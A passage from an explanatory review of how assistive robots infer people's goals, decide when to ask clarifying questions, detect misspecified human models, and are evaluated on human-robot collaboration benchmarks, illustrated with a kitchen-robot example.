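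People also give unhelpful answers, which makes a question worth less. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works out the effect for a robot that has failed at something. It can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. A repair costs 1, choosing the wrong repair costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, then

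expected cost of acting = 11 − 10p

expected cost of asking = 6 − 1.5p

At p = 0.4, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4, so the robot should ask. At p = 0.8, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8, so it should act. The two costs are equal at p = 0.59. If a question cost only 1, the robot should ask until it is 82% sure, and if a question cost 10, it should never ask. The robot therefore needs a different confidence threshold for a cook who enjoys chatting than for one who is trying to concentrate.

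Some robots ask whenever they are uncertain enough. BALI, the cooking system that works without a list of recipes, calculates the entropy of its belief, which is 0 when it is certain and log(n) when n goals are equally likely:

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

In Ghose and colleagues' method, the robot checks whether H is greater than C × log(n), where C is the current cost of interrupting. If so, it picks the question whose answer should reduce H the most.

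Entropy measures how unsure the robot is, even when the uncertainty doesn't affect what it should do next. Suppose the robot is certain that the cook isn't making muffins but thinks pancakes and an omelette are equally likely. With these three possible dishes, H is 63% of its maximum, so under BALI's rule the robot would ask whenever C is below 0.63. But both remaining dishes need the hob, so the answer wouldn't change the robot's next step.

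*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that estimates how useful an answer would be before asking a question. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the answers the user could give, updates its belief after each one, and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking and answering, is better than the expected result of acting now.

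One test of REVOIR used a text-based household simulation with cooking tasks such as preparing an omelette. The simulated users had preferences they hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied about 50% of these preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking a small fraction of the questions. When it also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59%. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

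In a second test, the assistants answered ambiguous factual questions. Versions of REVOIR that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many good answers but asked more questions, up to 2.8 times as many with one language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct wrong answers. REVOIR then asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. This gives a robot a reason to fetch the oat milk without asking, because the cook can easily send it back, but to ask before pouring it.

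Language models that reason for longer don't seem to make this trade-off by themselves. At higher reasoning settings, they asked very few questions and apparently used the extra reasoning to polish their answers.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful together but not separately. In the household test, it had to ask all its questions before starting work, though a real assistant would often do better to start and ask later. Its users were also language models, so the results don't show whether its questions would annoy people.

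Some questions become unnecessary if the robot waits. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot has to carry medicine to an injured person through an area with a fire, a net, smoke and a yellow box. It asks its operator about the fire and the smoke. It puts off asking about the net because the fire probably blocks the way, in which case the net may not matter. It never asks about the box because no good route passes it. Similarly, a kitchen robot doesn't need to ask about toppings until it knows the dish is oatmeal.

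The timing of a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research on office-style computer work, which found that the timing of an interruption affects the results of a task and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. The robot should therefore treat a question as more disruptive while the cook is flipping a pancake than while they are waiting for water to boil. Asking late also has a drawback, because the robot may already have heated the oven by then.

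People may decide whether to ask in much the same way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best action has a large expected loss compared with the action they would take if they knew everything. In the kitchen example, that loss is 6.2 points. If the proposal is right, a robot that asks for this reason should tend to ask when a human helper would.

### Calibrated requests for help

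All these calculations assume that the robot's probabilities are accurate. If it is 90% confident in its guesses but right only 60% of the time, it will ask too rarely. *MIGU* (2026), a system for following ambiguous instructions, keeps the most likely interpretations, enough to total at least 90% probability, then decides whether to carry out the best one or ask a yes-or-no question. If its probabilities are inaccurate, the interpretations it keeps may leave out the correct one more than 10% of the time.

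A statistical method called conformal prediction can use past examples to correct for badly calibrated probabilities. Suppose the robot has records of 99 breakfasts. For each one, it looks up the probability it had given to the dish the cook was actually making. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 20%. At each new breakfast, it keeps as candidates all dishes with a probability of at least 20%. If only one is left, it acts, and otherwise it asks. As long as new breakfasts are like the recorded ones, the candidates will include the true dish at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the calibration.

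After the cook takes the flour, this robot keeps both pancakes and muffins, because each is above the threshold at 47.4%, so it asks. If it had waited until the cook took a pan, only pancakes, at 81%, would have been above the threshold, and it would have lit the hob. A robot with poor probabilities would end up with a lower threshold, so it would keep more dishes and ask more often, as it should when its guesses are unreliable.

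The method ignores how bad a mistake would be and how much a question would inconvenience the cook, so it would ask the cook to choose between pancakes and an omelette even when the robot's next step is to turn on the hob for either one. Designers could combine the two approaches, using the calibrated set to decide which dishes to consider and the value of the answer to decide whether to ask. The 90% is also an average over many breakfasts, so a robot could achieve it while being right nearly every weekday and usually wrong on Sundays. It no longer holds if somebody new starts cooking.

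## Detecting and handling a wrong model of the person

Records of past breakfasts can correct a badly calibrated belief, but they don't help when the robot's model can't represent what the cook is doing. Roboticists call this misspecification. The robot that watched someone blow out eggs for Easter divided its belief among pancakes, muffins and an omelette, all wrong. Watching for longer doesn't fix the problem, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the hypotheses that the designers supplied.

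Models of people go wrong in several ways, which need different repairs:

| What is wrong | Example | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal or feature is missing | the cook is painting eggs | no goal on the list explains the actions | ask, then add it |
| People choose differently than the model assumes | the cook never thinks more than five minutes ahead | the same prediction fails again and again | model that kind of mistake |
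| The person had other options than the robot thinks | the cook hasn't seen the brown sugar | often not at all, sometimes as an "impossible" choice | check what the person could see and reach |
| Some options are near-duplicates | there are three whisks and one fork | predictions change with the number of whisks | count similar options together |

The symptoms overlap. A cook who keeps reaching past the brown sugar may dislike it, or may not know it's there.

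### Options the person didn't have

Noisy rationality compares what people did with what they could have done instead, so the robot needs a list of the alternatives. Suppose the cook takes white sugar while the brown sugar is behind the flour, where only the robot's camera can see it. The robot starts out 50% sure that the cook prefers white. If it counts both sugars as options, with one worth 1 point more than the other and β = 3, it becomes 95% sure. But if the cook noticed only the white sugar, they weren't choosing between the two, so the robot should stay at 50%.

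*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they don't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that thinks they compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging and higher prices. To find out which of these errors do the most damage, the researchers simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot inferred what the people valued and planned its own route. The researchers measured the damage as regret, meaning how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options.

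If the person had access to the best route and the robot's only error was to list extra ones, the error did no harm on average. If only the robot had thought of the best route, as with the cheap peanuts, average regret was 0.23. When the robot's list also left out some of the person's real options, average regret rose to 2.06, and the worst case was almost 25. The person might have only bad routes available and pick the least bad. If the even worse routes were missing from the robot's list, the chosen route looked like the worst one, and the robot concluded that the person liked walking a long way through lava.

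Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short. This guards against the worst case, but the sugar and the peanuts show that a long list can still mislead the robot. A kitchen robot can do better by keeping track of what the cook has seen, as Leonardo did with the snacks.

### Three whisks and a fork

Even a correct list of options can lead to wrong predictions, because the rule counts every option separately. If a fork and a whisk are equally good for beating eggs, the rule gives each a probability of 50%. If the drawer has two more identical whisks, the fork's probability drops to 25%, though nothing about the cook has changed.

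*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people choose as noisy rationality predicts. Participants chose a route around an obstacle on a screen. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. Noisy rationality predicts that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

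The proposed correction divides each option's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(option) ∝ exp(value) / (total similarity to all options, itself included)

Each of the three whisks then counts for a third, so the fork returns to 50%. For the routes, the correction predicts that 47.5% still go left. The observed 41% is statistically compatible with that prediction but not with the standard one, although the group was small.

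Near-duplicates matter more for robot arms than for cutlery, because any path has countless neighbours that differ by a millimetre. A robot using the standard rule learns too little from a demonstrated path if many similar paths are nearly as good, and too much if the path runs through a narrow gap between two obstacles. When people showed a real arm how to keep a cup away from a laptop, the correction made inferences from single demonstrations more consistent, but only when the computer compared each path with at most 100 others. The difference disappeared with 300 or more, and the standard rule was more consistent when all 12 people's demonstrations were pooled. Sampling more paths may therefore help as much as changing the rule.

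### Mistakes with a pattern

The rule works less well for people who make the same mistake every day, because it treats mistakes as random. Suppose an omelette is worth 3 to the cook and toast is worth 1, but the omelette takes ten minutes and the cook never thinks more than five minutes ahead, so they make toast every morning. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the cook values omelettes at 3 or at 0. With β = 1, it expects toast 12% of the time if the value is 3 and 73% of the time if it is 0. Watching the cook therefore makes its estimate worse, and its belief in the true value falls from 50% to 14% after one morning and to 0.4% after three.

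Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect across a range of biases. They altered one part at a time of the equation that describes an ideal planner, to simulate people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses or too sure of their control over events. A robot watched each simulated person act in small random worlds and tried to work out which of 64 utility functions that person had. When the robot assumed noisy rationality, its final belief could be worse than its initial one.

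Assuming the right type of bias recovered much of the loss, even when the assumed strength was wrong. In the toast example, suppose the robot knows the cook is short-sighted but thinks they look seven minutes ahead instead of five. It still expects toast from both kinds of cook, so it learns nothing from the toast, but it isn't misled either, and its estimate stays at 50%. Chan and colleagues also had the robot assume the wrong form of short-sightedness, for instance a steep discount on later rewards when the person really had a fixed horizon. That still worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

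They also found that some biases make people's preferences easier to infer, provided the robot models the bias accurately. A perfect chooser takes the blue bowl every time, whether it is worth 0.1 or 3 points more than the white one. A noisy chooser with β = 1 takes it 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 points and 95% of the time when it is 3, so the robot can infer how strongly they prefer the blue bowl from how often they take the white one.

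The effect was strong in a driving simulation with four possible utility functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever one they had, so the robot learned almost nothing about their utility function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For these drivers, the robot typically gave the true utility function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

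All these people were simulated, because nobody has independent access to a real person's utility function, and without it there is no right answer to check the robot against. Real people also combine several biases, and psychologists have surely not found them all. The results are a strong argument against assuming noisy rationality by default, but they don't show what to assume instead.

### Wants or mistakes?

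A robot that tries to learn people's biases along with their utilities can't separate the two from behaviour alone. If a cook leaves the omelette in the pan for five minutes every morning and it comes out brown, the cook may like it brown, or may want it pale and keep misjudging the time.

| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses | Best help |
|---|---|---|
| a soft omelette | forgets the time | a reminder after three minutes |
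| a brown omelette | well | none |
| anything but a brown omelette | always picks the worst option | take the pan off the heat |
| nothing in particular | follows a fixed routine | makes no difference |

Every row predicts a brown omelette every morning, so no number of mornings will change the odds between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to determine their utility function. They describe a person as a utility function plus a planner, which turns utilities into actions, biases included. For any utility function, some planner would produce the person's behaviour. More observation can't help, because they assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the robot does, the person might have a utility function for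 which the robot loses at least half as much as the worst possible robot could.

Noisy rationality has a simple case of this built in:

exp(β × value) = exp((−β) × (−value))

A person with a positive β would behave identically to someone with the opposite values and an equally large negative β, who tends to choose the options they value less. Robot designers rule out this second explanation by only allowing β to be zero or positive. That is a sensible assumption about people, but no data supports it over the alternative.

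Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. "The cook wants whatever the cook does" needs little more than a record of the behaviour. A sensible account also has to describe each bias and its strength, so it is probably longer. This is a conjecture, and the lengths depend on the programming language. The argument about the reversed account is stronger, because in any reasonable language that account needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one. A robot therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether the cook likes brown omelettes or hates them.

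If two theories of physics always make the same predictions, an engineer can use either. A forum post about the paper, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, makes this point about general relativity and a rival theory with identical predictions, and contrasts it with preferences. The choice between utility functions matters because a robot acts on the one it infers, reminding one cook about the pan and leaving another alone.

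One reply is that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Another reply is to look at how someone reaches a decision as well as at the decision itself. In their example, Alice has strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which from her code, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that chance, and brains have no labelled variables.

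The robot could also ask the person. This helps if the robot assumes that people usually know and say what they want, which is another normative assumption, though a mild one. The assumption isn't always safe, because people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Even a modest assumption about a person can help a robot infer what they want. Suppose the designers assume that a kitchen timer makes a cook less forgetful but doesn't change their taste. With the timer, a cook who wants a soft omelette should take it off the heat after three minutes 90% of the time, and one who wants it brown should do so 10% of the time. If the cook takes it off after three minutes on two mornings with the timer, the robot goes from 50% to 99% sure that they wanted it soft all along. Without the assumption, the robot could just as well conclude that the timer had given the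 cook a taste for soft omelettes.

The theorem gives reason to doubt that enough data will eventually correct a bad assumption about how people choose. It gives little reason to fear that a kitchen robot will conclude that the cook dislikes food, because the theorem is about a robot that assumes nothing about how people plan, and all real robots assume something.

Researchers have tried starting from noisy rationality and letting the model of the planner adapt to the person, as a compromise between assuming noisy rationality, which is too strong, and assuming only simplicity, which is too weak. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising, but the gains have been small so far. Chan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Rohin Shah and others in which learning the biases helped very little, apparently because the neural network that stood in for the planner was unreliable.

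### When no goal fits

A missing goal is easier to detect, because it tends to make everything the person does look irrational. The robot can pick this up by inferring β together with the goal, instead of fixing β in advance:

1. List the possible goals or weights θ, and several values of β from very low to high.
2. Give each pair of θ and β a starting probability.
3. When the person acts, work out how likely that action was under each pair.
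4. Update the belief: b′(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) × P(u_H | x, u_R, θ, β).
5. For each θ, find the most probable β. If it is below a chosen threshold for every θ, treat the model as incomplete.

The designers also have to fix the scale of θ, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

The procedure can be applied to the person with the Easter eggs, who has ten objects within reach. Each dish needs two of them, which are worth 1 point each, and the other eight are worth nothing. The robot considers β = 3 and β = 0, and starts out 90% sure that β = 3. The person takes a needle, paint and a brush, then a muffin tin to stand the eggs in while they dry.

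| Object taken | Belief in muffins, β fixed at 3 | Belief in muffins, β inferred | Belief that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| needle | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| paint | 33% | 33% | 72% |
| brush | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| muffin tin | 91% | 40% | 89% |

With β fixed, the robot learns nothing from the needle, paint and brush, since they are equally useless for all three dishes. After seeing one muffin tin, it is 91% sure the person wants to make muffins, and it heats the oven. If the robot also infers β, the first three objects have already given it evidence that its list explains this person badly, so it gives the tin much less weight. Even for muffins, β = 0 is now three times as probable as β = 3, which triggers the warning in step 5.

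*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's utility function had three features: how efficiently the arm moved, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from a laptop. It had no feature for the distance between the cup and the person's body. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show how it should move.

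When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their own bodies, to avoid spilling coffee on their clothes, no weights fit what they did. The robot's belief spread over all the weights, with β at its lowest values, which is the correct result when the robot can't represent a person's reason.

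The warning failed when the person started in a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the body now happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot confidently inferred that people were protecting the laptop. The opposite error occurred when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot did have. They lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured pushing it down at once, so single demonstrations looked poorly explained. Pooling all 12 demonstrations solved that problem.

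So a low β can mean that the person is clumsy, and a high β doesn't prove that the model is complete. The more features a robot has, the more often some combination of them will fit a demonstration by accident, so the robot needs more varied demonstrations to discover that no single set of weights fits them all. β also wouldn't have revealed a problem when the block-building robot was at its inference ceiling, because its partner was choosing well.

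### What to do when confidence falls

A robot that only has to keep out of someone's way usually handles a wrong model by predicting less precisely. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this with a small drone that shared a room with a person on foot. They treat β as "model confidence" rather than a measure of the person's rationality, since a person who walks around a puddle is rational but looks erratic to a drone that can't detect the puddle. The drone keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β. While the person walks straight to a known goal, the drone's estimate of β stays high and it predicts a narrow band of positions. When the person turns aside, the estimate drops, the predicted area widens and the drone leaves more room. The drone gradually gives older evidence less weight, so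 its confidence can recover.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. The drone either inferred β, its confidence in its model of the person, or used a fixed β that was high (10) or low (0.05).

| Situation | Result with inferred confidence |
|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | about as safe and fast as the others |
| Coffee spill the drone doesn't know about | kept further from the person than both, and arrived sooner |
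| Person walks to an unknown goal | similar distances, several seconds faster |

The drone with the low β also came closer to people at the spill, which is odd because it should have been the most cautious. One possible reason is the safety rule, which allowed any position with a collision probability of up to 1%. If the prediction were spread evenly over the test room, 3.66 metres square, the 30 cm square around the person would contain only 0.7% of it. The drone could then fly almost anywhere, even though the prediction gave no information about where the person was going. Spreading a prediction out therefore widens the margins only up to a point, and designers should check that uncertainty doesn't bring the collision probability of unsafe positions below the threshold. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the designers first decide how wide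 a range of human movement the robot must guard against, then set the lowest confidence level, the low β, to match.

The walks were recorded beforehand, so nobody could react to the drone. In traffic, lower confidence can change the decision, as it did for the merging car when β fell from 0.1 to 0.05.

A robot that is helping someone has to decide what to do with input it can't explain. If the robot and the person are working together, for instance carrying something, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask. If the robot is doing a job by itself and the person gives it an occasional push, they suggest that it may ignore pushes it can't explain.

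To recognise such pushes quickly, their robot compares each one with the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have done the same job, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. When k and λ are both 1 and the person pushes with a strength of 2, β̂ is about 1.3 if a push of 1.9 would have been enough. It is only 0.13 if 0.5 would have been enough, because most of the push went into something the robot doesn't measure. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to the probability that the push was about one of the robot's features.

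Twelve people corrected the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its regret was significantly lower with this method than when it learned from every push. When it had the feature, the methods did equally well. People's ratings of whether the robot had done the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods, probably because ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something wrong but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

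Ignoring people by default is also risky. Someone who pushes a cup of hot coffee away from their chest has a good reason, but a robot whose model has no feature for the person's body would carry on as before. It should at least give way for the moment, even if it doesn't change its weights. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe baseline policy when it sees a choice that is impossible under its model. Which policy is safe depends on the job, since standing still is fine for an arm holding a spoon but not for one holding a pan over a flame.

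### Learning the missing feature

If the robot only stops or backs off, the cook may have to push the cup away again tomorrow. The robot also has to find out what it got wrong. Sometimes it has the right feature but has misjudged its importance. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The person's paths pass the laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they do care but had too much else to think about.

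The paper gives each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

The demonstrations depend only on the product βθ, so a person who cares a lot about a feature but pays no attention to it looks the same as one who doesn't care. This is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and here the robot can solve it by directing the person's attention. It first measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup passes the laptop at 39, 40 and 41 cm, the person was probably controlling the distance. If it passes at 10, 35 and 60 cm, they probably weren't. The robot compares this variation with simulations in which each feature did or didn't count, and uses a language model to leave out features that are unlikely to matter. It then tells the person that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in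 mind.

If the distances still vary, the robot can conclude that the person doesn't care, assuming they paid attention this time. In simulation and with people teaching a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's utilities significantly better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of options to ask people to compare.

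This method only works for features that are already on the robot's list. When a feature is missing, the person can name it more easily than demonstrate it. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone tells a robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, and a language model edits the list. It adds a feature for distance to the laptop, including the code that measures it. It then broadens the feature to cover other electronics, guessing that the person would mind coffee on their phone too, and removes features that don't matter for the task, such as distance to a bowl. The robot then learns the weight of each feature from demonstrations.

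In a simple navigation test, an earlier method that could only add features earned the best possible reward when a feature was missing. When the robot needed to broaden an existing feature instead, the method scored 0.59 on a scale where 1 is the best possible route and 0 the worst. With all three kinds of edit, the new system consistently earned more reward than the other methods tested, including when real people phrased the corrections in their own words.

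The broadening step depends on the language model's guess about why the person spoke. Someone worried about a laptop may not want the robot to avoid the kettle, which is also electrical but which the robot may need for the next cup. The system also relies on the person to notice the problem and describe it. A robot that tracked β could bring up the problem first. After someone pushed the cup away from their body a second time, the robot could ask what it had missed.

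## Testing whether a robot understands people

A robot that fetches the milk just as the cook needs it may have worked out that the cook is making pancakes, or it may fetch the milk every morning. A single success can't tell these apart. Someone deciding whether to let the robot into a kitchen, a hospital ward or traffic has to measure at least four things:

- whether it infers the right goal, and how early
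- whether its probabilities match how often it is right
- whether the person and the robot together do better than the person alone
- how people find working with it

A good score on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

### Four measurements that can disagree

A robot's guess about a person's task is useful only while there is still something to help with, so a tester should score the guess at several points in the task. *STEP* (2026) does this with a system that identifies an assembly task from its first part. The system was right 74% of the time after 30% of the actions, 70% after 50%, 67% after 70%, and 75% after 90%. Such flat scores are a bad sign, because a robot that learned from each action should do better near the end than near the start.

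A prediction test can also give credit for noticing what someone is already doing. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a partner's next action during household chores. When the partner's current action no longer counted as a correct answer, the models' accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third.

Tests should score the timing of a robot's help separately. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) includes a 60-case test of guidance, warnings and other interactions. For warnings, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.71 out of 1 on the outcome, but its timing was off by 4.1 seconds on average. Testers should count early and late errors separately, because most warnings about a hot pan can come four seconds early without harm but are useless four seconds late.

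To check calibration, the tester groups the robot's guesses by how sure it was. Of the guesses it made with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. A common summary is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the robot gave its best guess, and y is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. Good calibration isn't enough by itself. If three dishes are equally common, a robot that gives each one a probability of one third every morning is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from watching.

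The joint result includes the time the pair takes, the mistakes they make and how much work the person still has to do. Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure how people experience the robot. Hoffman and colleagues trace the interest in anticipation partly to an early study, since replicated, that linked anticipation to more fluent teamwork and more satisfied users. But people don't always give higher ratings to robots that perform better. In the gift-box experiment by Pellegrinelli and colleagues, the robot that avoided every collision did not get significantly higher ratings than the others.

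Suppose three robots each help with 100 breakfasts. Starting on the right dish saves the cook 2 minutes, starting on the wrong one delays the cook by 6, and fetching the milk saves half a minute whichever dish it is.

- The confident robot names the right dish on 80 mornings. It always claims to be 95% sure and always starts at once.
- The careful robot names the right dish on only 75 mornings. On 60 mornings it is 95% sure, starts on the dish, and is right 57 times. On the other 40 it is 45% sure, would have been right 18 times, and fetches the milk instead.
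- The questioning robot has the same beliefs as the careful one, but on those 40 mornings it asks. The answer takes the cook 0.3 minutes, so each of these mornings saves 1.7.

| | Confident | Careful | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dish, before any question | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Minutes saved in 100 mornings | 40 | 116 | 164 |
| Cook's rating out of 5 (invented) | 2 | 4 | 2 |

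A tester would choose the confident robot based on accuracy alone, or the questioning robot based on time alone. This cook would choose the careful robot because they hate talking before they've had coffee.

### Simulated partners and real ones

Most tests in this field use simulated people, which are cheaper than real participants, don't get tired and can't be hurt, but a robot may learn to suit the simulator rather than real people. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* gives an example from its building task. Pairs of agents trained by reinforcement learning finished all ten of their attempts, and pairs of language-model planners finished six of ten. Mixed pairs, with one agent of each kind, finished none. Ten attempts is a small sample, but testing only the reinforcement-learning pairs would not have revealed this failure.

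In the best-known study of this problem, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. The study tested pairs in five small kitchens, including some where the cooks easily collide and others where the difficulty is dividing the work well. Some agents practised only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other AI agents. Another practised with a model that imitated human players.

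The researchers used different partners for practice and testing. They recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen, split the recordings in half, and trained one imitator on each half. The agent practised with the first imitator, and the second stood in for a human in the test.

| Test partner | Agents that practised with AI partners | Agent that practised with a human model |
|---|---|---|
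| Another agent trained the same way | excellent scores | not the point of the test |
| Simulated human | much lower, often no better than a plain imitator | much higher than the agents trained with AI partners |
| 60 real people | significantly lower overall | ahead in three kitchens, about level with the best rival in two |

The agents trained with AI partners had learned rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another they went round the counter in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way.

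The human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people learn an agent's habits and adapt to them, which the imitator couldn't do. The simulated test therefore exaggerated how badly the rigid agents would do with people. It probably also overstated how well the agent with the human model would do, since two imitators trained on the same group of players resemble each other more than either resembles a new person.

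Even a small mismatch between a planning program's model of its partner and the partner's actual behavior could make the program fail. The program did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but when it used the imitator trained on the other half of the recordings as its model, it often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. The loops lasted because neither the program nor its partner ever varied its choices in that test, so a real person might have broken them.

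Some of the real players also watched the agent or stood in its way instead of cooperating, apparently to see what it would do. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 such games before the main analysis. With those games included, the advantage over the agents trained only with copies of themselves was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense in a study of cooperation, but a test of a household robot should include such behavior, because children will also watch the robot or stand in its way to see what it does.

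Later researchers tried training with a wide variety of AI partners instead of human data, which Carroll and colleagues had suggested might work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that this can fail when the partners are varied but all efficient. When a player only wanted to make tomato soup, an agent trained this way ignored the tomatoes, added onions and ruined the order. The paper proposes adding training partners with inefficient preferences, such as a dislike of onions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in one of the original kitchens, and one method scored higher with them than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045).

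That is a real advance, though only in one kitchen. The imitators from 2019 have become a standard test, and *BCR-DRL* (2024) still uses them in place of human partners. As researchers keep tuning their methods against the same few imitators, a high score with them becomes weaker evidence that a method works with people.

A tester who has to use simulated people can at least check how lifelike they are. Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how well their simulated Minecraft players predicted real players' next actions. The pure imitators did slightly better than the models that combined imitation with planning, so a tester who judged simulators only by prediction would have chosen one that builds far too slowly. They tested each assistant with the simulated players it hadn't practised with, which is an easy way to find out whether it has learned to suit only one partner.

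### Household benchmarks

In the original Watch-And-Help, a robot watches a recording of someone doing a chore, infers the goal, and then helps with the same goal in a different simulated home. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) describes this as testing understanding through collaboration. The online version, which *NOPA* introduced, has no recording, so the robot must infer the goal while it helps. Goals include setting a table and stocking a fridge, and the robot doesn't know which objects the person wants, how many, or where they should go. If it is sure the person wants the plates but unsure whether they go on the table, it can hand them to the person.

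*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) instead tests how two partners divide the work when both receive the same request, such as filling two cups and taking them to the dining table. The benchmark has 100,000 such tasks and runs in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of homes that people and robots share. Habitat 3.0 also lets a real person control the human figure, but it is mainly a place to run tests and has no single score of its own.

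The newest of these benchmarks, *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests movement as well as planning. It has 13 tasks for a simulated robot arm, in which the human instructs the arm, works with it or disrupts it.

| Benchmark | What the robot must do | Human comparison | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Watch-And-Help | infer a household goal while helping | the person working alone | people about 20–23% faster with the best helpers |
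| PARTNR | share a chore that both partners know | 93% success, alone or in pairs | 83.6% for two AI agents, with perfect perception and motor skills |
| HRIBench | follow, join in with or cope with a human | none in the main results | 53% with an instructor, 50% with a collaborator, 10% with a disrupter |

In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to propose goals that would make a person's actions likely. In their Watch-And-Help test, twelve people controlled the human character in four household tasks. The trained model made them 19.7% faster and the much larger Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4% faster, a difference that wasn't significant. The same small model without the training made them only 2.6% faster.

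In these experiments, calibration affected how much the helper sped up the task. The trained model gave simulated people a 19.1% speedup. This fell to 10.3% when the model could propose only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% when its training no longer rewarded it for keeping several possibilities open. In a simpler block-moving game, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round, and the task ended before it picked anything up. A test that scored each guess separately would not reveal this problem, though newer models may be steadier.

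The PARTNR benchmark has the most informative comparison with people. In 2024, 129 participants did its chores alone, in pairs with one person controlling the robot, or with a robot run by a language model.

| Team | Success | Simulation steps | Robot's share of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
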